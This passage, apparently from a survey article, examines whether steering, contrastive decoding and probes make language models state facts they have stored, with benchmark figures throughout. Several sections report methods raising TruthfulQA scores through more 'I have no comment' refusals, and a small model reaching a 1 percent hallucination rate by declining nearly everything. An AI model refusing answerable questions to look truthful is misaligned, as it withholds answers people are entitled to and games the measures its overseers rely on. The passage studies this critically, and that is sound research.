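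Steering towards familiarity could still recover a fact if the model had stored it but failed to recognise the name. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested almost exactly this case. They asked about entities by rare aliases, much as someone might refer to the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar by his birth name, Lew Alcindor. They then set the known-entity feature to the value it takes for the common name, but this did not restore the accuracy the model had with that name.

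Che and Li also question whether these features control refusals in ordinary use. They reproduced the strong effect of the unknown-entity feature, but only by pushing it far beyond the values it takes on real text. Ferrando and colleagues had added a vector about twice as long as the activation. Within the natural range, changing the feature barely affected how often the model declined. A separate direction for refusing instructions did have an effect at natural values, so the test could detect one. The familiarity features may be only a small part of the mechanism, and extreme steering may cause refusals through a process the model does not normally use.

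### A test with no corrected answers

If a probe can detect from a model's activations that an answer is wrong, pushing those activations toward the ones behind right answers might correct it. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Detection Without Correction* on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion weights. They asked each model 500 questions from TriviaQA and trained probes to distinguish the activations behind right answers from those behind wrong ones. They used the difference between the average activations of the two groups as a steering vector. Just before the model began its answer, they shifted its activations along this vector by one, two or three standard deviations in either direction, at the layer where the probe worked best.

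Steering corrected no wrong answers for any model at any of the six strengths. Steering the final layer instead or sampling the answers did not change this result. Qwen2.5-7B, the most accurate model tested, had about 180 wrong answers. With no corrections in that many attempts, the true correction rate for this procedure at any given strength is probably below 2 percent.

This is good evidence against one simple form of steering, but it doesn't rule out others. Inference-time intervention shifts 48 attention heads at every token, while Roy and colleagues made a single shift at one layer and position. They acknowledge that a broader intervention might succeed. The smallest models also answered only about one question in ten correctly, and many of their errors probably involved facts they had never stored. All seven models are small by current standards, and only one was instruction-tuned.

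The direction itself was a weak candidate for steering. Roy and colleagues' probes had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.73. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, and random guessing scores 0.5. The activations before the answer begins may also encode little more than how hard or unfamiliar the question is. Making the later layers process a hard question as an easy one would not supply its answer, just as raising a familiarity feature did not supply facts about Wilson Brown.

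A result of exactly zero is also a little suspicious. Random noise sometimes made Yu and colleagues' models prefer the right answer, so a disturbance large enough to change many answers should correct a few by luck. Perhaps the steering was too weak to change most answers, or so strong that it ruined them. Counting how many answers changed would help distinguish these explanations.

Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. In most of the models, the probability a model assigned to its own answer detected errors better than the probe did. For Pythia-6.9B, the abstract puts that advantage at 0.157, but the results table gives AUCs of 0.761 and 0.660, a difference of 0.101. For Qwen2.5-7B, the advantage is 0.087 in the abstract and 0.081 in the table. These discrepancies concern detection and do not directly undermine the steering result, but they are a reason to want a replication.

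### When the answer is already available

Steering works better when the model can already produce the right answer under other conditions. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by whether the model knew the fact. They treated a fact as known if the model consistently answered direct questions about it correctly, and as unknown if it consistently failed. For known facts, they looked for reworded prompts with the same meaning that produced wrong answers. Steering reduced errors on known facts by up to 22 percent and on unknown facts by less than 8 percent.

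That difference is what we would expect from the distinction between selection errors and missing attributes. It matters less in practice, because the model would already have given the known answers to a plain question. Steering also failed to correct most of the errors on known facts.

Steering has a stronger effect when a model has to choose between its memory and a document. Zhan and colleagues tested their method, REAL, by giving Llama3-8B passages that contradicted facts it had memorised. Steering towards memory raised the share of answers that matched the memorised fact from 26.6 to 49.3 percent. Steering towards the passage raised the share that matched the passage from 42.7 to 80.2 percent. An earlier method, which applied the same kind of vectors at fewer layers, had already reached 47.5 and 77.7 percent, so REAL's choice of layers contributed little of the gain.

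In the first case, steering recovered stored facts that the model would otherwise not have stated. But the same technique, applied in the opposite direction, made the model repeat the passage's false answer more often. Steering controlled whether the model relied on its stored knowledge or on the passage, so improving accuracy required someone to know which was right.

### Dispositions and biographies

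Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting across 50 behaviours. They computed each vector from 200 examples, half meant to bring out the behaviour and half meant to avoid it, and added it at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 then scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the replies expressed the behaviour:

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
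|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but struggles to inject knowledge, such as the details of people's lives. The model could evidently imitate these people, since a short instruction to do so scored 89.1. If biographical knowledge was the obstacle, the difficulty was in drawing out what the model already knew, not in adding new knowledge.

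However, the scores are only indirect evidence about facts, because the judge rated how well a reply expressed the character and did not check its claims about Curie's life. Steering also did poorly at imitating a pirate, which depends more on vocabulary than on biographical facts. The prompt had the advantage of naming the person, whereas the vector had to convey an identity through an average of activations. Steering also made replies worse in general. Averaged over all behaviours, relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3.

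More recent work suggests that even dispositions are hard to steer reliably. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered replies from three small models, covering 150 concepts in style, conversation and persona. Across the strengths they tried, only 11 to 23 percent of attempts, depending on the model and method, produced a coherent reply with the intended property. Weak steering usually had no visible effect, and strong steering made the replies incoherent. The useful range in between varied greatly between concepts, so a strength that works for one question may fail on the next. Formatting was harder to steer than persona, so the difficulty of steering a behaviour cannot depend only on how much knowledge it requires.

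Hallucination was among the easiest to increase of the 50 behaviours in Bas and Novak's comparison. Steering raised its score by more than 60 points relative to prompting.

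## Do these methods produce more correct answers, or more refusals and better test scores?

Much of the evidence for decoding methods comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. One question is how long you should wait before filing a missing person report. The police will take a report immediately, but many people believe you have to wait 24 hours. A model could do well on these questions by not repeating myths, even if it had learned few facts.

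### What TruthfulQA rewards

When a model writes its own replies, a judge model rates each one separately for truthfulness and informativeness. Chuang and colleagues point out that a model could score 100 percent for truthfulness by always answering "I have no comment", because refusals count as truthful. Its informativeness score would be zero. The standard prompt includes this reply, so a model that follows instructions well may use it often.

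In the multiple-choice version, researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to a list of answers instead of having it write one. The strictest score, MC1, is the share of questions on which a designated true answer gets a higher probability than every false one. MC2 is the share of the probability that goes to true answers when there are several. Neither version requires the model to produce an obscure name or date.

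TriviaQA and PopQA give credit only for correct answers, so a refusal scores the same as an error. A method that turned every false answer into a refusal would make a model perfectly truthful on TruthfulQA but would not raise its TriviaQA score.

### Counting the refusals

Chuang and colleagues published refusal rates along with their other results, so we can see where the gains came from. For LLaMA-33B, contrastive decoding raised truthful replies from 62.5 to 81.5 percent, but informative replies fell from 69.0 to 45.0 percent and refusals rose from 38.1 to 62.7 percent. If we assume that the judge rated every refusal as truthful, subtracting refusals from truthful replies leaves the truthful answers:

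| Model and decoding (percent of replies) | Refusals | Truthful answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, ordinary | 38.1 | 24.4 | 37.5 |
| LLaMA-33B, contrastive decoding | 62.7 | 18.8 | 18.5 |
| LLaMA-33B, DoLa | 8.2 | 48.2 | 43.6 |
| LLaMA-65B, ordinary | 19.1 | 31.1 | 49.8 |
| LLaMA-65B, contrastive decoding | 44.6 | 30.4 | 25.0 |
| LLaMA-65B, DoLa | 4.8 | 49.5 | 45.7 |

Contrastive decoding halved the number of false answers from both models but did not increase the number of truthful ones. On LLaMA-65B, the number of truthful answers barely fell. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the weak model, LLaMA-7B, caused the refusals. It is worse at following instructions than the larger models, so it gives "I have no comment" a lower probability, and the contrast then raises that reply's score.

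DoLa, by contrast, made the models answer more often, and many of the extra answers were truthful. But on LLaMA-33B, false answers also rose, from 37.5 to 43.6 percent. When asked about the effects of red shoes, the model ordinarily had no comment, but with DoLa it replied that red shoes make it harder to hide. On LLaMA-65B, truthful answers rose by 18 percentage points while false ones fell by only 4, so most of the gain came from questions the model had declined to answer without DoLa.

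These figures are approximate because the judge was inconsistent. For LLaMA-33B under ordinary decoding, informative replies and refusals add up to 107 percent, so at least 7 percent of the replies counted as both.

The published score for replies that are both truthful and informative is also inconsistent between methods. For contrastive decoding, it equals the product of the two percentages (81.5 percent of 45.0 is 36.7), while for ordinary decoding and DoLa it is close to the share of replies that passed both tests. Nearly every reply from ordinary decoding and DoLa passed at least one test. If the same was true of contrastive decoding on LLaMA-33B, about 27 percent of its replies passed both, fewer than the 31.7 percent under ordinary decoding. The inconsistency does not affect DoLa's gains of 12 to 17 points on this score.

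### Does DoLa's gain carry over?

FACTOR is a useful check because a model can't refuse to answer. The model ranks four continuations of a passage, only one of which is factually correct. Chuang and colleagues found that DoLa raised accuracy on news articles by 1.4 to 3.7 points across all four sizes of LLaMA. On Wikipedia articles, the gain was 3.6 points for the two smaller models, 0.8 for LLaMA-33B and 0.2 for LLaMA-65B, where it amounts to six more correct choices on about 3,000 questions.

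Multiple-choice results on TruthfulQA were harder to interpret. DoLa raised MC2 by 13 to 23 points, but MC1 rose by 6.6 points for LLaMA-7B and changed little for the other models, with a 1.2-point drop for LLaMA-33B. DoLa spread out the scores of the candidate answers, which can change MC2 a lot even when the top-scoring answer stays the same.

In July 2026, *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* repeated these tests on ten models from the LLaMA, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. This time DoLa raised the TruthfulQA MC1 score of every model, by 1.6 to 9.3 points. On FACTOR's Wikipedia questions, it raised the scores of eight models by up to 5.1 points, but lowered LLaMA-65B's by 1.7 points and Gemma-2-2B's from 52.4 to 40.4 percent. Gemma-2-2B also fell from 67.7 to 46.5 percent on FACTOR's news questions, even though its MC1 score rose by more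 than 7 points.

On LLaMA-33B, the same study compared DoLa's usual rule for choosing an early layer with one that picks the layer whose attention is most spread out. Their MC1 scores were close, at 32 and 29 percent, but the model often got different questions right under each. It got 150 right with both rules, 111 only with the usual rule, and 87 only with the other. If the contrast reliably brought out stored facts, the choice of early layer should not matter so much to which questions the model gets right.

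### Tests of recall

O'Brien and Lewis found that contrastive decoding raised LLaMA-65B's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 51.0 to 56.8 percent. With the same settings, the method lowered the model's scores on two tests of recall, from 72.2 to 69.9 percent on TriviaQA and from 60.0 to 57.8 percent on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. The improvement in mathematics depended on the model writing out its reasoning first, and without the written steps they found no consistent benefit.

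The TriviaQA scores were too low because the answer key left out many acceptable answers. O'Brien and Lewis checked 100 answers marked wrong from each method and found that 49 were right under ordinary decoding and 46 under contrastive decoding. Extrapolating from those samples gives scores of 85.8 and 83.7 percent. The gap of 2.1 points is about the same as in the original scores, but with only 100 answers in each sample, the true gap could easily be zero or twice as large.

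A more recent method produced small gains instead of small losses. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *DeCoRe*, built the weak predictor by switching off a model's retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy relevant information from earlier in the text. They tested the tuned Llama-3 models, with either a fixed contrast or one that grows when the model is uncertain. These are the results for the fixed version, along with two older methods:

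| Model and method (percent) | TruthfulQA, MC1 | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 39.4 | 56.6 | 26.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, DeCoRe | 38.7 | 56.9 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, inference-time intervention | 43.7 | 48.4 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3-70B, ordinary | 49.6 | 74.8 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3-70B, DeCoRe | 51.3 | 74.8 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3-70B, contrastive decoding | 57.8 | 72.8 | 37.0 |

DeCoRe's largest gain on the two recall tests was 0.35 points, or about one more correct answer in 290 questions. Its uncertainty-based version did slightly worse than ordinary decoding on TriviaQA for both models. Gema and colleagues call the improvements in recall marginal and suggest that retrieval heads play little part in recalling facts, beyond moving information around.

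DeCoRe had more success when the model could read a document. In one test, the 8B model answered questions from passages that had another name in place of the true answer. DeCoRe raised the share of answers that matched the passage from 60.6 to 64.4 percent, and the uncertainty-based version raised it to 66.1. This makes sense for a method built around attention heads that copy from the text, but the matching answers were false.

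Two of the older methods raised TruthfulQA scores but reduced recall. With the 70B model, contrastive decoding gained 8 points on MC1 but lost 2 on TriviaQA and almost 4 on PopQA. Inference-time intervention, which steers the model using labelled TruthfulQA answers, raised the share of the 8B model's written replies on that benchmark that were both truthful and informative from 44.6 to 66.1 percent. The model's PopQA score fell by 11 points. DoLa barely affected recall, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 0.05.

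The judge was again unreliable. For the 70B model under ordinary decoding, 53 percent of the written replies on TruthfulQA were refusals, yet the judge rated 66 percent of replies both truthful and informative, so at least 19 percent must have been refusals that it rated informative. Scores on TriviaQA and PopQA are harder to inflate this way because they depend on matching an accepted answer.

### A controlled comparison

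The early studies mostly tested base models that scored poorly on TruthfulQA. Instruction-tuned models now score much higher without any intervention, which leaves less room for improvement. Sun (2026) tested 15 methods on five models with 1 to 70 billion weights, four of them instruction-tuned, in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*. The study used TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and HaluEval QA, a set of questions meant to provoke hallucinations, but did not test every method on every model and benchmark.

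Sun applied six controls, mainly to TRACE-LD, a small adapter network trained to adjust a frozen model's logits. Without any of these controls, and with training data that overlapped with TruthfulQA, the adapter seemed to raise the share of Llama-3-8B's replies that were both truthful and informative by 7.5 points.

| Control | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Training on another benchmark | The gain falls from 7.5 points to 1.0 |
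| Different judges and instructions for judging | The change is +1.0, −3.0 or −21.0 points |
| Simple alternatives | Lowering the temperature to 0.3 gains 2.0 points with no training |
| Matching for length, or leaving out refusals | The gain falls to 0.5 points, or becomes a loss of 2.2 |
| Confidence intervals, on all 817 questions | A loss of 2.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from −4.9 to +1.1 |
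| Three random seeds | Scores vary by about 1.3 points either way |

The choice of judge made the biggest difference. Ordinary greedy replies scored 59, 83 or 70 percent depending on the judge model and its instructions, so a reported gain of a few points means little without a second judge. Sun reports a gain of 7.5 points when 27 percent of the training data overlapped, but a separate experiment with the same overlap produced a loss of 1.5 points. The overlap may well matter, but this control doesn't establish that it inflated the gain.

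The adapter's edits suggest why it failed. It changed about 15 percent of the tokens, and just over half of those were function words, such as "the" and "of". A method that corrected facts should have mostly changed names, dates and other content. Trying 43 training configurations changed the truthfulness score by no more than 4 points.

Sun tested the better-known methods on Llama-3-8B with only 100 TruthfulQA questions. Greedy decoding scored 59 percent, slightly higher than the best of seven versions of DoLa (58), contrastive decoding (57) and inference-time intervention (56). Contrastive decoding showed the familiar trade-off, raising the share of truthful replies from 66 to 93 percent but lowering the share of informative ones from 69 to 61 percent.

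This is decent evidence that the large gains on older base models don't carry over. Even 100 questions would probably have been enough to show an improvement of 12 to 17 points, like the one Chuang and colleagues reported for DoLa, but not a gain of 3 points. Sun estimates that even 200 questions can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. Sun also had to rewrite DoLa and inference-time intervention because the original DoLa code doesn't work with Llama-3, and a flaw in the new versions could have hidden a benefit.

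The strength of the contrast matters too. Sun's main comparison uses contrastive decoding at a strength of 0.5. In a separate test of several strengths, the weakest (0.1) scored 66 percent, 7 points above greedy decoding in the main comparison. The difference may be due to chance, but it weakens the claim that no earlier method beat a simple change of temperature.

Two gains held up better, and both came from making the model write more before answering. Self-critique, in which the model reviews and revises its first reply, raised the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 64.1 percent on all 817 questions (95 percent interval for the gain: 0.5 to 5.6 points). This was the only statistically significant result among the three methods Sun tested at full scale, and it would fall just short of significance after correcting for the three comparisons. Self-critique had almost no effect on recall, with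 TriviaQA scores changing by −0.3 points for Llama-3-8B and +0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The other was chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason before it answers:

| Change with chain-of-thought (points) | TruthfulQA | HaluEval QA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +12.0 | +19.4 | +5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | +29.5 | +16.0 |

The TriviaQA gains amount to about 28 and 80 more correct answers in 500, far more than any contrastive method has achieved there. Longer replies don't explain the TruthfulQA gain, because a version that kept its replies to half the usual length did slightly better. However, that gain was measured on only 200 questions, and self-critique's apparent gain of 12 points on samples of 100 and 200 shrank to 3 on the full benchmark.

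### Better scores for the wrong reasons

Research on models that describe images gives the clearest examples of a contrast raising test scores without working as its designers intended. These models sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture. In visual contrastive decoding, the weak predictor is the same model given a blurred or noisy version of the picture. Its predictions should depend more on which objects usually appear together, and subtracting its scores should remove that influence.

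Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, examined results on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The right answer is yes half the time. On one set of pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes only 39.2 percent of the time and was 87.1 percent accurate. The contrast raised the share of yes answers to 46.4 percent and accuracy to 88.6 percent. But on another set, where the model already answered yes too often, the contrast increased its yes answers further, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent. The weak predictor mostly answered no because its picture was noisy, so subtracting its scores pushed the answers towards yes.

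To check this explanation, Yin and colleagues built two sham methods that could not help a model see. The first added an instruction to answer yes if possible, and the second changed the answer to yes whenever the two probabilities were close. On the first set of pictures, the first sham scored 87.6 percent and the second scored 89.6 percent, which was higher than the real method's score.

The plausibility mask produced a second false gain. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 91.2 percent to "No", the right answer, and 8.8 percent to "Yes". Sampling gives the wrong answer about one time in eleven. A mask that removes tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability removes "Yes", so the model is always right, as it would have been with greedy decoding. On two of three question sets, the mask alone gave LLaVA-1.5-7B nearly all of the full method's improvement. On the third,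 it gave 1.6 of the 2.8 points.

In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that by the eighth layer, a probe could read from LLaVA's activations whether an object was present. Contrastive decoding didn't use that information. To work as intended, it needed to push false "Yes" answers towards "No" more than true ones, but it distinguished between the two with an AUC of 0.523, barely above chance. When the researchers replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size, scores for image captions stayed the same or improved.

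These results don't transfer directly to recall of facts. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which the mask always keeps, so the mask cannot explain a gain over a greedy baseline. When O'Brien and Lewis tried the mask by itself on mathematics problems, it helped with one sample per problem but not with a majority vote over many samples, where the full contrast did help. The shift towards yes, however, closely resembles one in text, where contrastive decoding moved LLaMA's replies towards "I have no comment" and this raised its TruthfulQA score.

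### What a refusal is worth

When wrong answers do harm, a model can become more useful by refusing questions it would probably get wrong. Suppose a right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses a point and a refusal scores zero. A model is asked 100 questions, and it has a 90 percent chance of being right on 60 of them and a 20 percent chance on the other 40. If it answers everything, it can expect 62 right answers and 38 wrong ones, for a score of 24. If it declines the 40 hard questions, it can expect 54 right and 6 wrong, for a score of 48. Its score doubles even though its accuracy over all 100 questions falls from 62 to 54 percent.

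If a wrong answer loses c points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50 percent when an error loses one point and 75 percent when it loses three.

The ranking of decoding methods depends on the penalty for an error. If truthful answers in the LLaMA-33B results above count as right and each error loses one point, ordinary decoding scores −13 points per 100 questions, contrastive decoding about 0 and DoLa +5. If each error loses three points, the scores are −88, −37 and −83. Contrastive decoding overtakes DoLa once the penalty reaches about 1.2 points. At three points, a model that refused every question would beat all three methods.

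A good method would therefore decline only when the model is likely to be wrong. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, designed one for questions that come with a passage, which may or may not be relevant. For each token, the model computes three sets of logits: from the question alone, from the question with the passage, and from a prompt that tells it to decline if it lacks the answer. The method then adds them together,

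final = w₁ × question alone + w₂ × with passage + (1 − w₁ − w₂) × told to decline.

The weights w₁ and w₂ are meant to reflect how much information each source adds over a prompt with placeholders for the question and passage. If neither source helps much, the weights might be 0.1 and 0.2, and the prompt to decline gets the remaining 0.7. If the passage clearly contains the answer, w₂ is large and the model answers from it.

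Kim and colleagues tested this on questions that a model had either answered consistently well or never answered correctly in repeated samples. They paired each question with a relevant passage and an irrelevant one, so a quarter of the cases had no usable source and the model should have declined. These are the results for the tuned Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA questions:

| Method (percent of cases) | Right | Declined | Wrong |
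|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt | 50.0 | 0.3 | 49.8 |
| Passage and an instruction to decline if unsure | 45.1 | 19.0 | 35.9 |
| Combining logits, without the option to decline | 67.0 | 0.4 | 32.6 |
| Combining logits, with the option to decline | 60.0 | 16.7 | 23.3 |

The option to decline removed 9 wrong answers per 100 cases, but also 7 right ones. If each wrong answer loses one point, the score improves only slightly, from 34 to 37, but the improvement is much larger if each loses three. Just telling the model to decline produced fewer right answers and more wrong ones than this method. The test leaves out questions that the model sometimes gets right, which are probably the hardest to judge. The method also uses about twice as much computation as greedy decoding.

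Some benchmarks now penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argued that grading without penalising errors encourages developers to build models that attempt every question. Its AA-Omniscience test asks difficult factual questions, and the main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. When the firm introduced the test in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

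The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* describes as the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct, including refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. In late 2025, the rate was 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 48 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

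Newer models know more, but at least one of the best still usually guesses when it doesn't know the answer. On a 2026 results page, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort as the most accurate model, with 67 percent of questions answered correctly and a main score of 43. The difference implies that it answered about 24 percent of questions wrongly, or roughly 73 percent of those it did not get right. GPT-6 Astra had the highest main score, at 44.

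MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on that page, 1 percent. A model can reach such a rate by declining almost every question it would get wrong, even if it can answer few questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* scores accuracy and the avoidance of guessing separately in its overall index of model intelligence, and gives accuracy twice the weight.

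## How much do models store that they fail to say?

A model that declines a question or answers it wrongly may still have stored the fact. The clearest demonstrations use models trained on text about invented people, because the researchers then know exactly what the text contained. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies that gave each person's birthday, birthplace, university, employer and a few other details. They tuned the models on questions and answers about half of these people, then tested the models on the same kinds of question about the other half.

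When each biography had appeared in only one wording, the models could reproduce it but answered few of the questions. They answered most of them when the training text had described each person several times, with different wording and sentence order. Probes suggested that this was because, after varied training, the activations at a person's name already contained that person's details. After training on a single wording, a detail often became readable only once the model had processed the earlier parts of the biography. A question about someone's employer includes the name but not those earlier parts, so the model often can't retrieve the answer.

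The facts were in the weights, but even tuning on many similar questions did not make them available. A change in decoding would probably not help either, unless it got the model to recite the biography first.

### Ranking answers that a model rarely gives

Researchers who study ordinary models did not write the training text, so they need indirect tests of what the models store. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether a model's activations rank right answers above wrong ones better than its output probabilities do. They used tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with about 1,700 questions for each. The questions asked who someone married, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. A model will almost never name the right spouse by chance, as it sometimes could with a capital.

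For each question, the researchers collected the greedy answer and 1,000 samples, and had a larger model judge which were correct. For the 64 percent of questions whose samples lacked the reference answer, they added it. They then compared K, the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scored higher, for a linear probe and three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of calling a proposed answer correct.

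They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model could answer. From each question, they took the model's correct greedy answer and a wrong answer sampled at a high temperature. Since both answers belonged to the same question, the probe could not succeed just by detecting unfamiliar questions.

The probe ranked answers better than every external score, for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40 percent higher than the best external score's (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama. Among the external scores, the model's judgement of a proposed answer always did best, so part of what the models failed to generate was still available from their output.

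One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores were:

| Candidate | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
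| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma usually answered "BMW". It occasionally answered "Volvo", which counts as correct, but never "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. The probe ranked both correct answers first, but it gave "Volvo Buses" less than a 50 percent chance of being right and scored "Volvo" only 0.015 above "BMW Group". A perfect K means that the ranking is right, but the probe can still be quite uncertain about every candidate.

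For 56 percent of the questions, all the sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues report that in 9 percent of questions the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had never generated it. The figure falls to 7.2 percent, or roughly 120 questions per model, when counting only questions where no correct wording appeared among the samples and the reference answer had a probability below 1 percent. Luck is unlikely to explain many of these cases. The number of answers judged for the marriage questions implies an average of more than 200 different candidates per question, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first.

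The probe may also have learned what reference answers look like. The right answers in its training set all matched the wording of the reference database exactly, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce odd strings. The probe might therefore rank an answer copied from the database highly because of its wording. A good control would be to add the reference answer from a different question of the same kind, such as the name of another person's spouse, and check that the probe doesn't rank it first.

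### What a better choice among samples gains

If a probe can rank answers, a system can sample many and return the one it ranks highest. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with the same 1,000 samples:

| Method | Right answers, average of three models (percent) |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 22.3 |
| Sample that the probe ranks first | 23.7 |
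| The same, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3 |

The probe's 12 percent relative gain over greedy decoding is only 2.5 percentage points, or about 42 more right answers in 1,700. Picking the most probable sample achieves 1.1 of those points without using activations. The comparison omits the model's own judgement of each sample, which had been the best external score, so the activations may have contributed less than the remaining 1.4 points.

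A large gap in K may bring only a small gain in accuracy. Gemma had the most hidden knowledge of the three models by that measure, yet choosing answers with a probe raised its accuracy by just one point, from 22.7 to 23.7 percent. Part of the explanation may be that relative gaps are large when the baseline is low.

Adding the missing right answers raised accuracy by 52 percent over greedy decoding. No decoding method could use this procedure, because it requires knowing the answer in advance. The result estimates how much the probe could gain if something else proposed better candidates. In the bottom row, at least one sample was right for 44 percent of questions, but the probe picked a right one only about half the time. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of those right samples were guesses rather than knowledge.

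### Stored facts in larger models

The companies behind the largest models rarely let outsiders read the activations, and Calderon and colleagues therefore rely on behaviour alone. They applied their tests of storage (completing the original passage) and recall (answering all four questions, two in each direction) to 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Every fact falls into one of five profiles:

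| Model (percent of facts) | Not stored | Stored, not recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly | Inferred without storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models had stored between 95 and 98 percent of the facts, but without thinking, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. Most of their errors therefore concerned facts they had stored. Gemma3-27B had not stored almost a quarter of the facts, and it had stored another 40 percent but did not recall them directly.

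The storage figures apply to a favourable set of facts. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to include it in training data, and they looked for facts that even small models might have stored. A benchmark drawn from local newspapers or technical manuals would probably include more facts that the models haven't stored.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that making models larger improves storage more than recall. In the Gemma3 family, the share of facts that the model stored but could not recall, even with thinking, rose from 13 percent at 1 billion weights to about 32 percent at 27 billion. But larger models also store many more facts that they could fail to recall. As a share of stored facts, direct recall improved greatly with size, from about 6 percent at 1 billion weights to 24 percent at 4 billion, 37 percent at 12 billion and 47 percent at 27 billion.

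### Rare facts and reversed questions

GPT-5 stores most rare facts but directly recalls them less often than popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. GPT-5 had stored 90.7 percent of the rare facts and 98.4 percent of the popular ones. It directly recalled 52.9 percent of the stored rare facts and 77.8 percent of the stored popular ones.

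Out of 100 rare facts, GPT-5 failed to store 9 and stored another 43 that it didn't recall. For popular facts, the figures were 2 and 22, so recall accounts for most of the gap between rare and popular facts. For Gemma3-27B, the figures were 35 and 44 for rare facts and 12 and 38 for popular ones, so storage accounts for most of the gap. A model like Gemma would still store many more of these facts if it were larger or trained on more data, while GPT-5 has few left to store on this benchmark.

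Storage also matters more for rare facts than the percentages suggest. GPT-5 was nearly six times as likely to have failed to store a rare fact as a popular one, but only about twice as likely to fail to recall one that it had stored. The storage gap looks small in percentage points because GPT-5 had stored almost every fact, rare or popular.

Reversing a question made it harder for all but one of the models. GPT-5 recalled 83 percent of its stored facts when the questions followed the order of the original sentence, and 74 percent when they reversed it. When given four options to choose from, it did better on the reversed questions, scoring 91 percent compared with 86 percent on the others. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, since the model can recognise an answer it fails to produce.

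Their published example shows a weakness in that argument. One reversed question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Anyone can rule out Friends Again from the question alone. If many reversed questions have such options, the multiple-choice scores exaggerate how well models know the answers.

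### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tests, but it counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 80 percent chance of passing each test or question, it would appear to store 96 percent of the facts (1 − 0.2²) and recall only 41 percent (0.8⁴). Real results for the same fact are far from independent, so these scoring rules distort the actual results less, but they always widen the gap between storage and recall.

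A fairer comparison leaves out the reversed questions, because both storage tests run in the original direction. Calderon and colleagues report results for each direction separately:

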